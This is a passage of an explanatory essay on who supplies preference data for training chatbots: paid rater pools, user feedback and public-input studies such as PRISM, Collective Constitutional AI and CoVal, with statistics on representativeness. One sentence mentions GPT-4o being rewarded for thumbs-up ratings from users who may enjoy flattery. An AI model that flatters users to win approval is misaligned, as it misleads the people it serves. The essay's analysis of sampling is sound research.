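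Chalkidis suggests several reasons for the decline. Companies may want to protect a competitive advantage. They may also have had little new to report about human feedback, because their attention had moved to reasoning and tool use, and AI feedback had replaced some of the human work. Even if these reasons are right, people may still be doing this work. Chalkidis cites journalists' reports since 2023 that companies outsource it, mainly to poorer countries. The developers' own documents don't acknowledge this outsourcing.

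### Where selection happens

Even a developer with no view about who its raters should be selects them several times over.

The selection of raters begins with the choice of vendor, because only people registered with a vendor can receive the work. OpenAI used two vendors for InstructGPT, and Anthropic used two platforms in 2022. For WebGPT, a research model that answered questions by searching the web, OpenAI started with freelancers from Upwork and then expanded through the vendor Surge AI.

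Where a company recruits and how much it pays both affect who becomes a rater. Anthropic's restriction to the United States excluded most of the world. When a company recruits internationally, the same hourly rate may be a good wage in Dhaka and a poor one in Chicago, so it attracts people in different circumstances in each city. Seventeen of the 19 InstructGPT raters who answered a survey about the job agreed that the pay was fair. This is a good sign about how they were treated, but people who thought the pay was too low would probably have left or never applied.

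Language tests narrow the pool further. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) says raters are supposed to have a suitable level of education and excellent English. Meta tested grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. Such tests make sense when the work is in English, as more than 96% of InstructGPT's data was. But they also exclude people whose views on topics such as religion or family life may differ from those of fluent English speakers, so the developer never learns their preferences.

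Screening raters for agreement with researchers can change the make-up of the pool even when group membership isn't a criterion. Suppose equal numbers of applicants from two groups take a 20-question test, and they pass if they match the researchers' answers on at least 15 questions. Members of group 1 tend to agree with the researchers 80% of the time, and members of group 2 70% of the time. About 80% of group 1 will pass but only 42% of group 2, so group 1 makes up 66% of those hired. In the earlier example, where 70% of group 1 and 20% of group 2 preferred answer A, this would raise the pooled preference for A from 45% to 53% and reverse which answer the model learns to prefer. The effect could be larger, since the test also selects the members of each group who think most like the researchers.

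OpenAI has one piece of evidence that its screening mattered less than this. It hired more raters from the same vendors without testing them, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters did. They also agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened raters did (77% compared with 73%). But nearly everyone would prefer a model that follows instructions to one that doesn't. Only about 8% of the prompts used to train the reward model asked for opinionated content, and about 1% asked for a moral judgement, so differences in values had few chances to show. And because both groups came from the same vendors, comparing them can't show how the choice of vendors affected the ratings.

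AI developers also choose which raters to keep based on their work. Anthropic kept the people whose conversations its researchers admired and banned a small number whose data were very poor. For *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI gave candidates a paid trial of a few hours, checked their work by hand and then monitored how far they agreed with the researchers and one another. The resulting team was highly educated, usually with at least an undergraduate degree. Dropping people for inconsistency, even as quality control, can change the results. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

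### How a few people supply most of the data

The raters who remain don't contribute equally. Ten Upwork freelancers and 46 people from Surge AI worked on WebGPT, and the five most active supplied around half of the data. At Anthropic, about 20 people supplied roughly 80% of the data.

One way to express this is to ask how many equally active raters would produce the same concentration. Take each person's share of the data, square it, add up the squares and divide 1 by the total. If 50 people each contribute 2%, the sum is 50 × 0.02² = 0.02, and 1/0.02 gives 50, as it should. For WebGPT, suppose the top five contributed 10% each and the other 51 shared the remaining half equally:

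1 / (5 × 0.10² + 51 × 0.0098²) ≈ 18

In this sense the team of 56 was equivalent to about 18 people. Any inequality within the two groups would lower the number further. The same calculation for Anthropic gives at most about 31, regardless of how many occasional workers produced the last fifth of the data. These figures measure only how concentrated the work was, not whether the busiest people had unusual preferences.

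Counting raters would miss any differences in how much each person rates. The earlier example assumed that everyone rates equally often. If a pool of 100 raters had 50 from each group, its demographic table would match the country exactly. But if ten members of group 1 worked full-time and supplied half of all ratings, while the other 90 people shared the rest equally, group 1 would supply 72% of the ratings. The pooled preference for A would be 56%, compared with 45% in the country, and the reward gap would be +0.25 instead of −0.20.

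InstructGPT's data collection did little to limit the influence of any one contractor's taste. For most comparisons, only one contractor judged the responses, because paying several people to judge the same ones would have cost more. The reward model's training set had about 33,000 prompts, or some 830 per contractor if they shared the work equally. Contractors ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs, so an average contractor could have supplied roughly 5,000 to 30,000 preference pairs. OpenAI limited each customer to 200 prompts in the dataset but described no similar limit for raters.

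### The paid pools under both tests

Neither of the 2022 pools passes the process-based test. They fail its first condition because neither company named a population for its raters to represent. Ouyang and colleagues expressly declined to claim that their contractors were the right source of preferences. The pools also fail the later conditions. The sampling frames were the registers of a few vendors, and selection depended on test scores, researchers' opinions and the workers' own willingness, so nobody can calculate anyone's probability of being included.

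The composition-based test also requires a reference population, which an outsider has to choose. Anthropic's general workers matched American adults well by gender but poorly by age, since only two of the 115 were 65 or older, compared with roughly one in five American adults. Of the 18 InstructGPT raters who gave a nationality, three were American and eight were Filipino or Bangladeshi, a mix that resembles no obvious population. One could compare the raters with the customers whose prompts they judged, but OpenAI published no profile of those customers.

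Both companies' tables also show each group's share of the raters, but the reward model learns from ratings. Neither company published each group's share of the comparisons, which one would need to find out whose preferences dominated. For the 2025 models in Chalkidis's survey, outsiders can't check either share.

### Users as a second pool

Users are the other source of ratings. OpenAI has confirmed that it used their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. It has also asked ChatGPT users to choose between two responses. Lodoen and Orchard, who reproduce one such screen, presume that OpenAI uses these choices to train a future reward model.

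A person's opinion can reach the training data only after several steps, the first of which is becoming a user. Customers of InstructGPT, an early example, didn't rate responses for training, but they wrote about 80% of the prompts used to train the reward model. Most had come off a waiting list that began with OpenAI's own employees, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this had biased the group towards the company's networks. ChatGPT's users are a far broader group, but they still exclude people without internet access, people who distrust chatbots and people who tried one and gave up. Because that last group has left, developers don't get ratings from the people who disliked the model most.

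Users can rate an answer only if the product gives them a way to. A thumbs button may appear under every answer in one version of an app and be hidden or absent in another, for example when a different company has built its own service on the model. Users see side-by-side comparisons only when the developer decides to show them. The developer may also have to discard feedback from customers who haven't agreed to let it train on their data.

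Finally, the user has to respond. Most people have little reason to rate an adequate answer, so those who do may be unusually pleased, annoyed or conscientious. Suppose a product has 100 million users, of whom 45% prefer style A and 55% prefer style B. If 2% of the first group and 1% of the second answer a request for feedback, the company receives 900,000 votes for A and 550,000 for B. It would wrongly conclude that most users prefer A, because its estimate of 62% support is 17 points too high, even though the standard error is only about 0.04 percentage points.

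This is an opt-in sample, and its size reflects how many people could have volunteered. Heavy users also have more chances to click, so a minority may supply most of the feedback here as well. A cap on ratings per account, like OpenAI's cap on prompts, would limit any one person's influence, but it would not correct the difference between 2% and 1%.

Under the process-based test, users have one advantage over paid raters. If the target population is the product's current users, the company's user accounts give it a nearly complete sampling frame, and it can send feedback requests with known probabilities. It still doesn't know each user's chance of answering. The accounts are not an adequate frame for any wider population, such as all adults in the countries where the product is sold, because they leave out people who don't use it.

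The composition-based test is also easier to carry out, because the company has some information about the users who didn't rate outputs. It can compare their country, language, subscription and frequency of use with those of users who did, and it can check which topics attract the most ratings. It usually has no reliable record of people's education, religion or politics. It also can't tell from its logs whether people who rate outputs enjoy flattery more than people who don't, which OpenAI would have needed to know before rewarding GPT-4o for thumbs-up ratings.

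## How have public-input studies found their participants?

Researchers who run public-input studies can name a target population and set quotas, which the companies that hired raters in 2022 didn't do. But the researchers still need willing participants. At least three of four large projects published between 2024 and 2026 found participants through firms that maintain pools of volunteers.

### A sample of people who talk about AI

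In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that also runs the international survey series Global Dialogues, set out to train a model on a constitution written by the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) defines that public as adults in the United States. The researchers used the survey company PureSpectrum to select 1,002 people who would match that population on age, gender, income and geography. They couldn't include race because they relied on PureSpectrum's demographic tracking tools.

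Candidates first answered two screening questions. One asked which topics they had discussed with friends or family in the last month, with generative AI listed alongside the economy, TikTok and the 2024 elections. The other asked what kinds of news articles they had read in the last four months. Only people who picked generative AI both times were invited. In the paper's main text, the researchers describe this screen more mildly, as a way to remove people with no familiarity with the subject. They added it because pilots without it had attracted more spam.

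Huang and colleagues assumed that the screen would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But the screen was much stricter than that, requiring people to have recently both read about the technology and talked about it. Suppose a quarter of adults would pass the screen, and 70% of them agree with some statement, compared with 50% of everyone else. The sample would show 70% agreement when the true figure for all adults is 55%. Matching on age, gender, income and geography would not reveal the difference.

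The sample therefore does well on a composition-based test that covers those four characteristics, but badly on one that includes interest in AI, which is probably more closely related to people's views on chatbots than income is. It fails the process-based test because nobody knows how likely a given American was to be available through PureSpectrum, and the screen excluded adults who ignored AI. The researchers call the sample representative but also say they want to avoid strong claims that it represents the whole US public.

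### From votes to a constitution

Respondents used a modified version of Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They could agree, disagree or pass, and had to vote on 30 statements before writing one. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Respondents contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes, an average of 38 per person (the paper gives 34). The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and requests that a constitution can't fulfil, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

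To choose among them, the researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the respondents into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. A statement's score is the probability that a random member of one group agrees with it, multiplied by the same probability for the other group:

consensus = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

The formula doesn't include group size. If 70% of one group and 20% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, whether the groups make up 80% and 20% of the sample or half each. A simple vote count would show 60% support in the first case and 45% in the second. The measure therefore offers some protection against a lopsided sample, as long as the smaller group has enough members for the software to find it, but it can't account for people missing from the sample.

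The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. They wanted the two documents to be similar in length so that the same training procedure would work for both. The resulting cut-off was 0.723, so a statement that 85% of each group supported would have just missed it. If the votes were spread evenly over the 275 statements and the groups were equal in size, the random error in a score near the cut-off would be about 0.1 in either direction. Chance therefore partly determined which statements near the cut-off were included. Most statements were fairly uncontroversial, with a median score of 0.70. The researchers merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions to choose one response over another.

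Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. Both used the same human feedback about helpfulness, so the preferences of ordinary raters also helped shape the "public" model. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public one emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more, and it more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

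The two models scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the standard one) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes. When a researcher asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why it was real, and the standard model refused to answer.

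The researchers also gave both models questions from American opinion surveys, and both answered more like liberals than like conservatives. The public model, whose constitution was written by Americans, matched every political group slightly less well than the standard model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. The weaker match isn't necessarily a failure, because many respondents had asked for an impartial AI, and people may not want a chatbot to share their politics.

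Huang and colleagues could not directly measure whether a model followed its constitution. Their experiment compared a public constitution with a company's, not one group of respondents with another, so it can't show what 1,002 people who had never discussed AI would have written, or whether a model trained on their principles would have behaved differently.

### PRISM's two kinds of sample

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings of chatbot responses by 1,500 people. The participants lived in 38 countries; reports about PRISM often mention 75, which is the number of countries they were born in. The researchers recruited them on Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies, and paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. Participants had to speak English but didn't have to show an interest in AI, and 10% said they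 were not familiar with language models at all.

Prolific could supply samples for the United Kingdom and the United States matched to simplified census figures on age, ethnicity and gender, with at least 300 people in each. The researchers later found that both samples still differed somewhat from recent census data, and they partly corrected for this.

No such service existed for other countries, and most of Prolific's remaining workers lived in Europe and North America, so the researchers opened separate studies in 33 countries and set quotas that gave each region of the world a similar number of places. They balanced each national group by gender where they could. They wanted the British and American samples to be miniatures of their populations and the rest of PRISM to provide coverage of different populations. Both are among the meanings of "representative" that Kruskal and Mosteller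 collected.

The two national samples come reasonably close to passing the composition-based test on three characteristics. The full group of 1,500 doesn't resemble any population, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that it is disproportionately white, Western and educated. None of the samples passes the process-based test, because Prolific's workers chose to join and nobody knows how likely any particular adult was to join.

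The 1,500 participants first answered a survey about themselves and about how an AI should behave. Of these, 1,396 then talked to chatbots, usually in six conversations on subjects they chose. The researchers asked for two of the six to be about the participant's values and two about something controversial. In each conversation, up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer from 1 to 100.

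The models' popularity varied by region. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall, and a small model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher among Africans. Some of this variation is probably noise. When the researchers repeatedly drew random samples of 100 participants, the scores of the ten leading models varied so much that their ranges largely overlapped, and scores from a regional group of similar size would be just as unstable.

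### Who gets to choose the model

Kirk and colleagues also used the British and American samples to simulate what happens when a small group chooses a model for everyone. They drew a group of participants, found the model that the group rated highest on average and assumed the whole population had to use it. They then measured how well that model suited different people, either by their average rating of it or by how often they had preferred it when they saw it. The groups were either 10, 20, 50 or 100 people drawn from the whole national sample, or 100 people who were all men, all white or all aged 45 or over.

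Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that suited the population poorly. In the American data, groups of men chose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by equally large groups drawn from everyone. When a restricted group made the choice, people outside it tended to be worse off.

Groups of 100 white Americans seemed to choose slightly better for the population as a whole than groups of 100 drawn from the full sample, but non-white Americans were worse off. This complicates the case for representative groups, because anyone judging selection methods only by average satisfaction would favour excluding the minority. The white groups may have done better on average because white participants, who are a majority, agree with one another more and so settle more reliably on the majority's favourite.

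When American participants saw the most popular model alongside three others, they chose it at most 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A representative group can help find the best single model, but on this evidence no single model would be most people's first choice.

The simulation has two limits. The groups chose among finished models, whereas raters influence a model while developers are training it. The "population" was also made up of people from Prolific, so the simulation can't detect any preference that Prolific's members share and other people don't. (Other researchers have since reused PRISM's ratings to test whether a weighted lottery can correct an unbalanced pool.)

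### What people mean by truthful

Before the conversations, PRISM asked participants to describe in their own words how an AI should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analyzed all 1,500 answers in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and fewer than a quarter of participants mentioned any other single value. Among those who asked for truthfulness, some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinions, and some wanted unpopular views. Participants also disagreed about whether an AI should seem human and how strict its safeguards should be.

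These percentages may understate how many people hold a value, because the answers averaged 40 words and a person who left out truthfulness might well have agreed with it if asked. The percentages also depend on judgments about which values an answer expresses, and two people who coded the same answers reached only moderate agreement. Because of how PRISM recruited, 49% isn't an estimate for any country or for the world.

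Still, the findings are a reason to be careful with the high consensus on Polis. Nearly everyone will vote for a statement such as "The AI should be honest", even if they would disagree about which of two answers is the honest one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may share a principle but differ over how to apply it. Changing the form of the question can therefore make the same population look more united or more divided.

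### Meta's respondents and its raters

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), mostly researchers at Meta, drew on two separate groups of people. They first surveyed 15,000 respondents to learn what kinds of answers people prefer. They then hired 3,603 raters to produce Community Alignment, a public dataset for training models.

The polling company YouGov recruited the respondents in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. It matched each national sample to the population on age, gender, education and region, and the American sample also on race. Of the four projects, this one has the strongest claim to pass a composition-based test, partly because the others either didn't match on education or didn't report doing so. People received the survey in a language of their country, which in India meant Hindi or English and excluded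 anyone who reads neither. The survey fails the process-based test for the same reason as PRISM, since YouGov's panels consist of people who signed up to answer its questions.

The survey used 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. Each respondent saw 20 of them and chose among four responses to each. The researchers prepared two of the responses to lean towards opposite values and a third to be balanced. The fourth was an ordinary response from Meta's Llama 3.3.

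Most of the prompts concerned two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival", an emphasis on economic and physical security, to "self-expression", an emphasis on personal autonomy.

Respondents differed widely on both scales within every country, but the countries didn't differ much from one another. So for these prompts, sampling more countries would have added little variety. The choice of people within each country mattered more, and country quotas don't affect that choice.

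The researchers gave 21 language models the same prompts in English and scored the answers on the same scales. Almost all the models' scores fell on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of respondents scored at least as high on both scales as the lowest-scoring models. This comparison leaves out cases where respondents chose the ordinary Llama response, so it may overstate how dissatisfied people were with existing model responses.

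The 3,603 raters came from a data-labelling platform, which paid them between $28 and $90 an hour depending on their country and education. They made 233,319 comparisons, about two-thirds of them in languages other than English. The researchers selected 2,215 of these raters to form subsets for all five countries, balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. PRISM's comparable British and American subsets together contain 473 people.

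Zhang and colleagues call the YouGov samples nationally representative but deliberately avoid the term for the raters, which is close to the restraint that Chasalow and Levy recommend. They matched the raters on fewer characteristics, so the people whose choices can train a model are less well matched to their countries than the survey participants are.

### When the candidate responses are all alike

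Diverse raters can teach a model their preferences only if the responses they compare differ in ways that matter to those preferences. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that affirms the user's faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model offers two secular replies, a religious rater has to choose between them on other grounds, such as length or warmth, and the resulting preference pair contains no information about faith. A reward model trained on such pairs can't learn how raters value a religious reply relative to a secular one, however many religious raters the developer recruits.

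Developers usually produce the candidate responses by having one or more models answer the same prompt several times independently. When the researchers did this with their survey prompts, on average only 15% of sets of four responses included one with traditional values, and 30% included one with survival values. Making the models choose their words more randomly didn't reliably help.

The researchers got much better results when they asked a model to write all four responses at once and to make them represent diverse values. The share of sets with a traditional response rose to 60%, and the share with a survival response rose to 53%. A rater who judges 20 sets would then see a traditional response in about 12 of them instead of three. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely.

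The researchers tested how this affects training, using prompts from PRISM and three sets of candidate responses. One set came from a single model generating each response independently, another was PRISM's original set from 21 models, and the third came from a single model using the new method. GPT-4o simulated a rater who always favoured a given value, such as tradition. The researchers then trained Llama models on its choices and measured how often the trained model's answers expressed that value better than the original model's did.

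Models trained on choices between independently written responses won about as often as chance would predict, even when the responses came from 21 different models. With the new method, the trained models won roughly 70% to 90% of the time. The simulated rater had the same preferences throughout, so a lack of diversity among raters can't explain the failures. GPT-4o made mistakes, and it judged both the training data and the final results. But this was true in all three conditions, so the comparison between them is still fairly reliable.

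PRISM has diverse raters, but its data may miss much of what distinguishes them because the responses they rated gave them no opportunity to express it. Community Alignment opened each conversation with three responses written to differ from one another and one ordinary Llama response.

### OpenAI's respondents and the Model Spec

OpenAI's collective alignment study of August 2025 had a less clearly defined target population. The company wants its models to reflect the values of all the people it serves, and it recruited about 1,000 respondents living in 19 countries. Around a third lived in the United States, and others in countries including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. All had to be able to read English, although they could explain their choices in their own language. OpenAI reported a wide spread of ages, education levels and experience with AI, but did not name a recruiter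 or mention any quotas.

If the target is the world's adults, the sample fails the composition-based test, because the United States has about 4% of the world's population. If the target is OpenAI's users, the test requires a profile of them. The sample fails the process-based test in either case. OpenAI itself says that the English requirement and other criteria introduced selection bias.

Each respondent reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four responses to each, without reading the Model Spec. OpenAI had generated three of the responses to reflect different opinions about the best answer and added one from GPT-4o. This mix should have avoided much of the sameness that Meta's researchers found. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to the Spec. When that model was GPT-5 Thinking, its rankings agreed with the respondents' about 80% of the time.

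This result is weaker than 80% approval of the Spec would be, because it measures agreement with one model's reading of a document that leaves a lot open. As OpenAI points out, the model had also already learned from human preference data, so it might have agreed with people fairly often even without the Spec. If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, random rankings would have scored 50%. People disagreed with the Spec most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, which the average doesn't show.

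OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In the first, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the respondents'. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the respondents' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that respondents would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed.

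The respondents had only an advisory role, as even a perfectly representative sample would have had. OpenAI's staff decided what to adopt in an internal review, where they weighed the respondents' preferences against safety policy, planned product changes and risks that don't show up in single conversations, such as large-scale political manipulation. They accepted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. OpenAI didn't check with the respondents that the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

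### CoVal's returning and new respondents

Besides ranking the responses, people in the same study gave reasons by rating possible criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and they could write their own criteria. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the results for 986 prompts, with about 15,000 criteria, in *CoVal*.

The dataset has two versions. The full version keeps criteria that contradict each other. For a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, it includes one request to leave out religious commentary and another to explain the Islamic context. The core version keeps at most four compatible, highly rated criteria for each prompt. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the dominant views among the respondents. Summarising the answers can therefore remove the views of a minority that the recruiters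 took care to include.

To test whether the criteria predicted people's preferences, the researchers ran a follow-up study on 140 of the prompts. Of the 982 respondents, 685 had taken part in the original study, and the other 297, from 31 countries, were new. The respondents ranked new responses, which the researchers had also scored against the criteria. In both groups, respondents preferred the higher-scoring response in a little over 60% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%.

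The similar result among newcomers is good evidence that the criteria weren't specific to the people who wrote them, but much weaker evidence about the public, because everyone in both groups had volunteered. About a third of the original group didn't take part again, and those who did may have been more interested. Hitzig and colleagues say that recruitment channels, eligibility rules and people's decisions to opt in all shaped their results, and that better sampling is needed to extend them to other settings.

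### How many people judge each item

A sample's overall make-up doesn't tell you who judged a particular statement or prompt. The number of people behind each one varies enormously between the projects:

| Project | People in the sample | People per item |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 1,002 | About 139 per statement, if votes were evenly spread |
| Kirk and colleagues | 1,500 | Usually one per prompt |
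| Zhang and colleagues, survey | 15,000 | About 5,000 per prompt |
| Zhang and colleagues, raters | 3,603 | At least 10 for 2,582 of the prompts |
| Hitzig and colleagues, original study | About 1,000 | About 17 per prompt |

Seventeen people judged a typical CoVal prompt. If a third of them lived in the United States, about 11 would have lived in the other 18 countries, so at least seven of those countries would have had nobody. Even if the 17 were a random sample of the right population, a percentage based on their answers would have a margin of error of about 24 points.

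PRISM usually has one person per prompt because participants wrote their own prompts, but some happened to ask nearly the same thing. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists.

Of these exercises, only Meta's survey could measure each country's preferences on each prompt. If its five national samples were equal in size, about 1,000 people per country judged each prompt, which keeps the random error to about 3 percentage points. This was feasible because the survey had only 60 prompts. Training data needs far more variety. If 1,000 people had judged every prompt in Community Alignment, its 233,319 comparisons would have covered only about 233 prompts.

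## How is a sample's make-up tested, and what does a match miss?

Most accounts of a sample give a few percentages and leave readers to judge whether they are close enough to the population's. Statisticians can measure the mismatch with a single number, the total variation distance (TVD). They divide people into groups, find the difference between each group's share of the sample (p) and its share of the population (q), add up the absolute differences, and halve the total. They halve it because any surplus in some groups is matched by an equal shortage in others, so the sum counts the mismatch twice.

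Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, subtract this distance from 1 to get a score, the GRI:

GRI = 1 − ½ Σ|p − q|

The Σ means that one adds up the gaps for all the groups. A score of 1 means that every group has the right share, and 0 means that the sample and the population have no group in common. For the 80–20 rater pool and a country with two equal groups, the score is

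1 − ½ × (|0.8 − 0.5| + |0.2 − 0.5|) = 0.70

To match the country, the developer would have to replace 30% of the raters with members of the other group.

The TVD also limits how far the pool's average can be from the population's. In the earlier example, the pool preferred answer A 60% of the time and the country 45%, an error of 15 points. This equals the TVD of 0.30 times the 50-point gap between the two groups' preferences. With more than two groups, the largest error the pool's make-up can cause is the TVD times the gap between the groups most and least in favour of A. But this limit holds only if the raters from each group have the same preferences, on average, as the rest of their group.

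The score doesn't show which group is underrepresented. A 20–80 pool also gets 0.70, although it prefers A only 30% of the time. A pool can also score high while leaving a group out entirely. If a religious minority makes up 5% of a country, a pool with nobody from it can still score 0.95, and Hadfield and Konya call anything above 0.8 "excellent". They therefore add a Diversity Score, which is based on the groups large enough to expect at least one member in a proportional sample and counts how many of them have one.

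The GRI also doesn't measure how people got into the sample. The ten volunteers from the AI forum in the earlier example, six urban and four rural, score a perfect 1.00 on where they live, while ten people drawn by a fair lottery from the same population would average about 0.88.

### One survey, scores from 0.99 to 0.34

Hadfield and Konya applied the index to seven waves of Global Dialogues, a survey of attitudes to AI with about 1,000 people per wave from 50 to 70 countries. Hadfield works for the Collective Intelligence Project, which runs the survey, and Prolific helped with the sampling. The survey did not score well, and the code and population figures are public, so others can check the scores.

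| Categories compared | Average GRI | Highest achievable with 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.99 | Not reported |
| Continent | 0.83 | Not reported |
| Religion | 0.81 | Not reported |
| Country | 0.60 | Not reported |
| Country by religion | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Country by urban or rural home | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| Country by gender by age | 0.34 | 0.79 |

The index rates the same people an "excellent" match for the world on gender and a "poor" match on country, gender and age combined. A reader can't tell from the word "representative" which of these comparisons it is based on.

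Scores fall as the categories get finer because broad categories let errors cancel. If a researcher compares only continents, too many people from one African country can make up for too few from another. In the same way, the pool with no rural people under 45 scores 1.00 on age and 1.00 on urban or rural home, but 0.60 on the four combinations. Splitting a category can never raise the score, so a score on broad categories is an upper limit for finer ones. About a third of the respondents in OpenAI's collective alignment study lived in the United States, which has 4% of the world's people. Dividing the world into the United States and everywhere else gives a GRI of about 0.71, so a country-by-country score could not be higher.

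Finer categories also lower the highest score a sample can get. If a population has ten equal groups and a company hires five raters, at least five groups will have nobody, so the GRI can't exceed 0.50. Hadfield and Konya's division by country, gender and age has 2,699 cells. In a sample of 1,000, an average cell's proportional share is 0.37 of a person, but the sample can only include whole people. Hadfield and Konya simulated the best possible allocation many times and estimated that the maximum score for these cells rises from 0.43 with 100 people to 0.87 with 2,000.

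The ceiling depends on more than the number of cells. Splitting people by country and religion gives 1,607 cells, and splitting them by country and urban or rural home gives 449, but the two ceilings are nearly the same because a few large religions account for most people in most countries.

Comparing a score with its ceiling, the highest score a sample of that size could achieve, shows how much of the mismatch was unavoidable. When people are grouped by country, gender and age together, Global Dialogues falls 0.66 short of a perfect match. About 0.21 of that comes from the sample's size, and the other 0.45 from who took part. Its score is 43% of the ceiling for a sample of 1,000.

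A larger sample does not always score better. The World Values Survey, which uses probability sampling, interviewed about 57,600 people per wave on average but scores only 0.20 on the same cells. It covers about 40 countries per wave, compared with about 59 for Global Dialogues, and every cell in a missing country counts as a shortage. That penalty is reasonable for describing the world, but the lower score is a poor reason to prefer Global Dialogues for describing one of the 40 countries, where the World Values Survey has far more respondents and selects them better.

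Hadfield and Konya acknowledge that the choice of population in the formula is a value judgement. They count every person in the world equally but accept that a survey on AI governance might give more weight to countries with more influence over AI. They also offer a version for researchers who need enough people from small groups to study them. It sets each group's target share in proportion to the square root of its population share. If two groups make up 90% and 10% of a country, their targets are 75% and 25%. A pool that meets those targets scores 1.00 on this version and 0.85 on the ordinary GRI.

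### Two matched samples of Americans

The index covers only the characteristics that researchers include in it. Hadfield and Konya chose theirs partly because reliable figures for them exist in nearly every country, a criterion that excludes politics and experience with AI. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) shows that a sample can be unrepresentative on characteristics nobody has matched.

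The three researchers, from the non-profit Sentience Institute, asked two groups of American adults the same questions about AI in November and December 2024. They recruited 1,099 people through Ipsos and other survey panels, with targets for age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income. They recruited the other 1,510 through Prolific's "Representative Sample" option, the kind of service that supplied PRISM's British and American participants.

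On the characteristics in Prolific's quotas, its sample does well. From the published percentages, its GRI against census figures is 0.99 for sex, 0.98 for age and 0.89 for ethnicity, where the main problem was a shortage of Hispanic people (8% compared with 19%). Other characteristics differed much more between the two samples:

| | Ipsos | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 39% | 51% |
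| Did not finish high school | 10% | 1% |
| Average politics (1 very liberal, 5 very conservative) | 3.14 | 2.83 |
| Atheist, agnostic or no religion | 22% | 36% |
| Had talked with an AI or robot | 29% | 64% |
| Worked with AI | 19% | 31% |
| Supported a ban on developing sentient AI | 66% | 57% |

The samples also differed significantly on 82% of the survey's items. With groups this large, a gap of about four percentage points is statistically significant, so many of these differences could be small. The Prolific respondents scored lower on all six summary scales. They attributed less of a mind to AI, felt less threatened by it and expressed less moral concern for it. Effect sizes calculated from the published test statistics were moderate for moral concern (about 0.45 of a standard deviation) and small for the other five scales (0.14 to 0.22).

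Before making these comparisons, Pauketat and colleagues weighted the Ipsos sample on all six of its target characteristics but the Prolific sample only on age, sex and ethnicity, in line with how each was recruited. The Prolific results therefore still reflected a surplus of graduates, and we can't tell from the 82% whether adjusting for education would have helped.

To answer that question, they used Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which estimates how much of the gap between two groups' averages comes from the groups having different kinds of members. The average for moral concern was 2.94 in the Ipsos sample and 2.51 in the Prolific one, a gap of 0.43. The characteristics in their model, which included age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI, accounted for 4.3% of that gap, or about 0.02. For four of the six scales the percentage was negative, meaning that Prolific's mix of people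 should have produced higher scores than the Ipsos sample's. Exposure to AI is one characteristic that should have raised Prolific's scores. People who read and watched more about AI tended to show more moral concern for it, and Prolific had more such people, yet its average was lower.

So adjusting one sample for its known characteristics couldn't have made it match the other. Prolific's members differed in some other way that Pauketat and colleagues didn't measure.

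It's less clear which sample was closer to the American public. Pauketat and colleagues call the Ipsos sample nationally representative, but it came from commercial panels with quotas, so the description rests on the sample's make-up and not on how people were selected. Careless respondents who agree with everything could have raised some of its scores. They can't be the whole explanation, because the Ipsos respondents reported less experience with AI, and careless agreement would have raised those figures too. The survey was also mostly about sentient AI, an unfamiliar subject on which opinions may be easier to sway than on whether a chatbot's answer is helpful.

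### Opt-in samples against official figures

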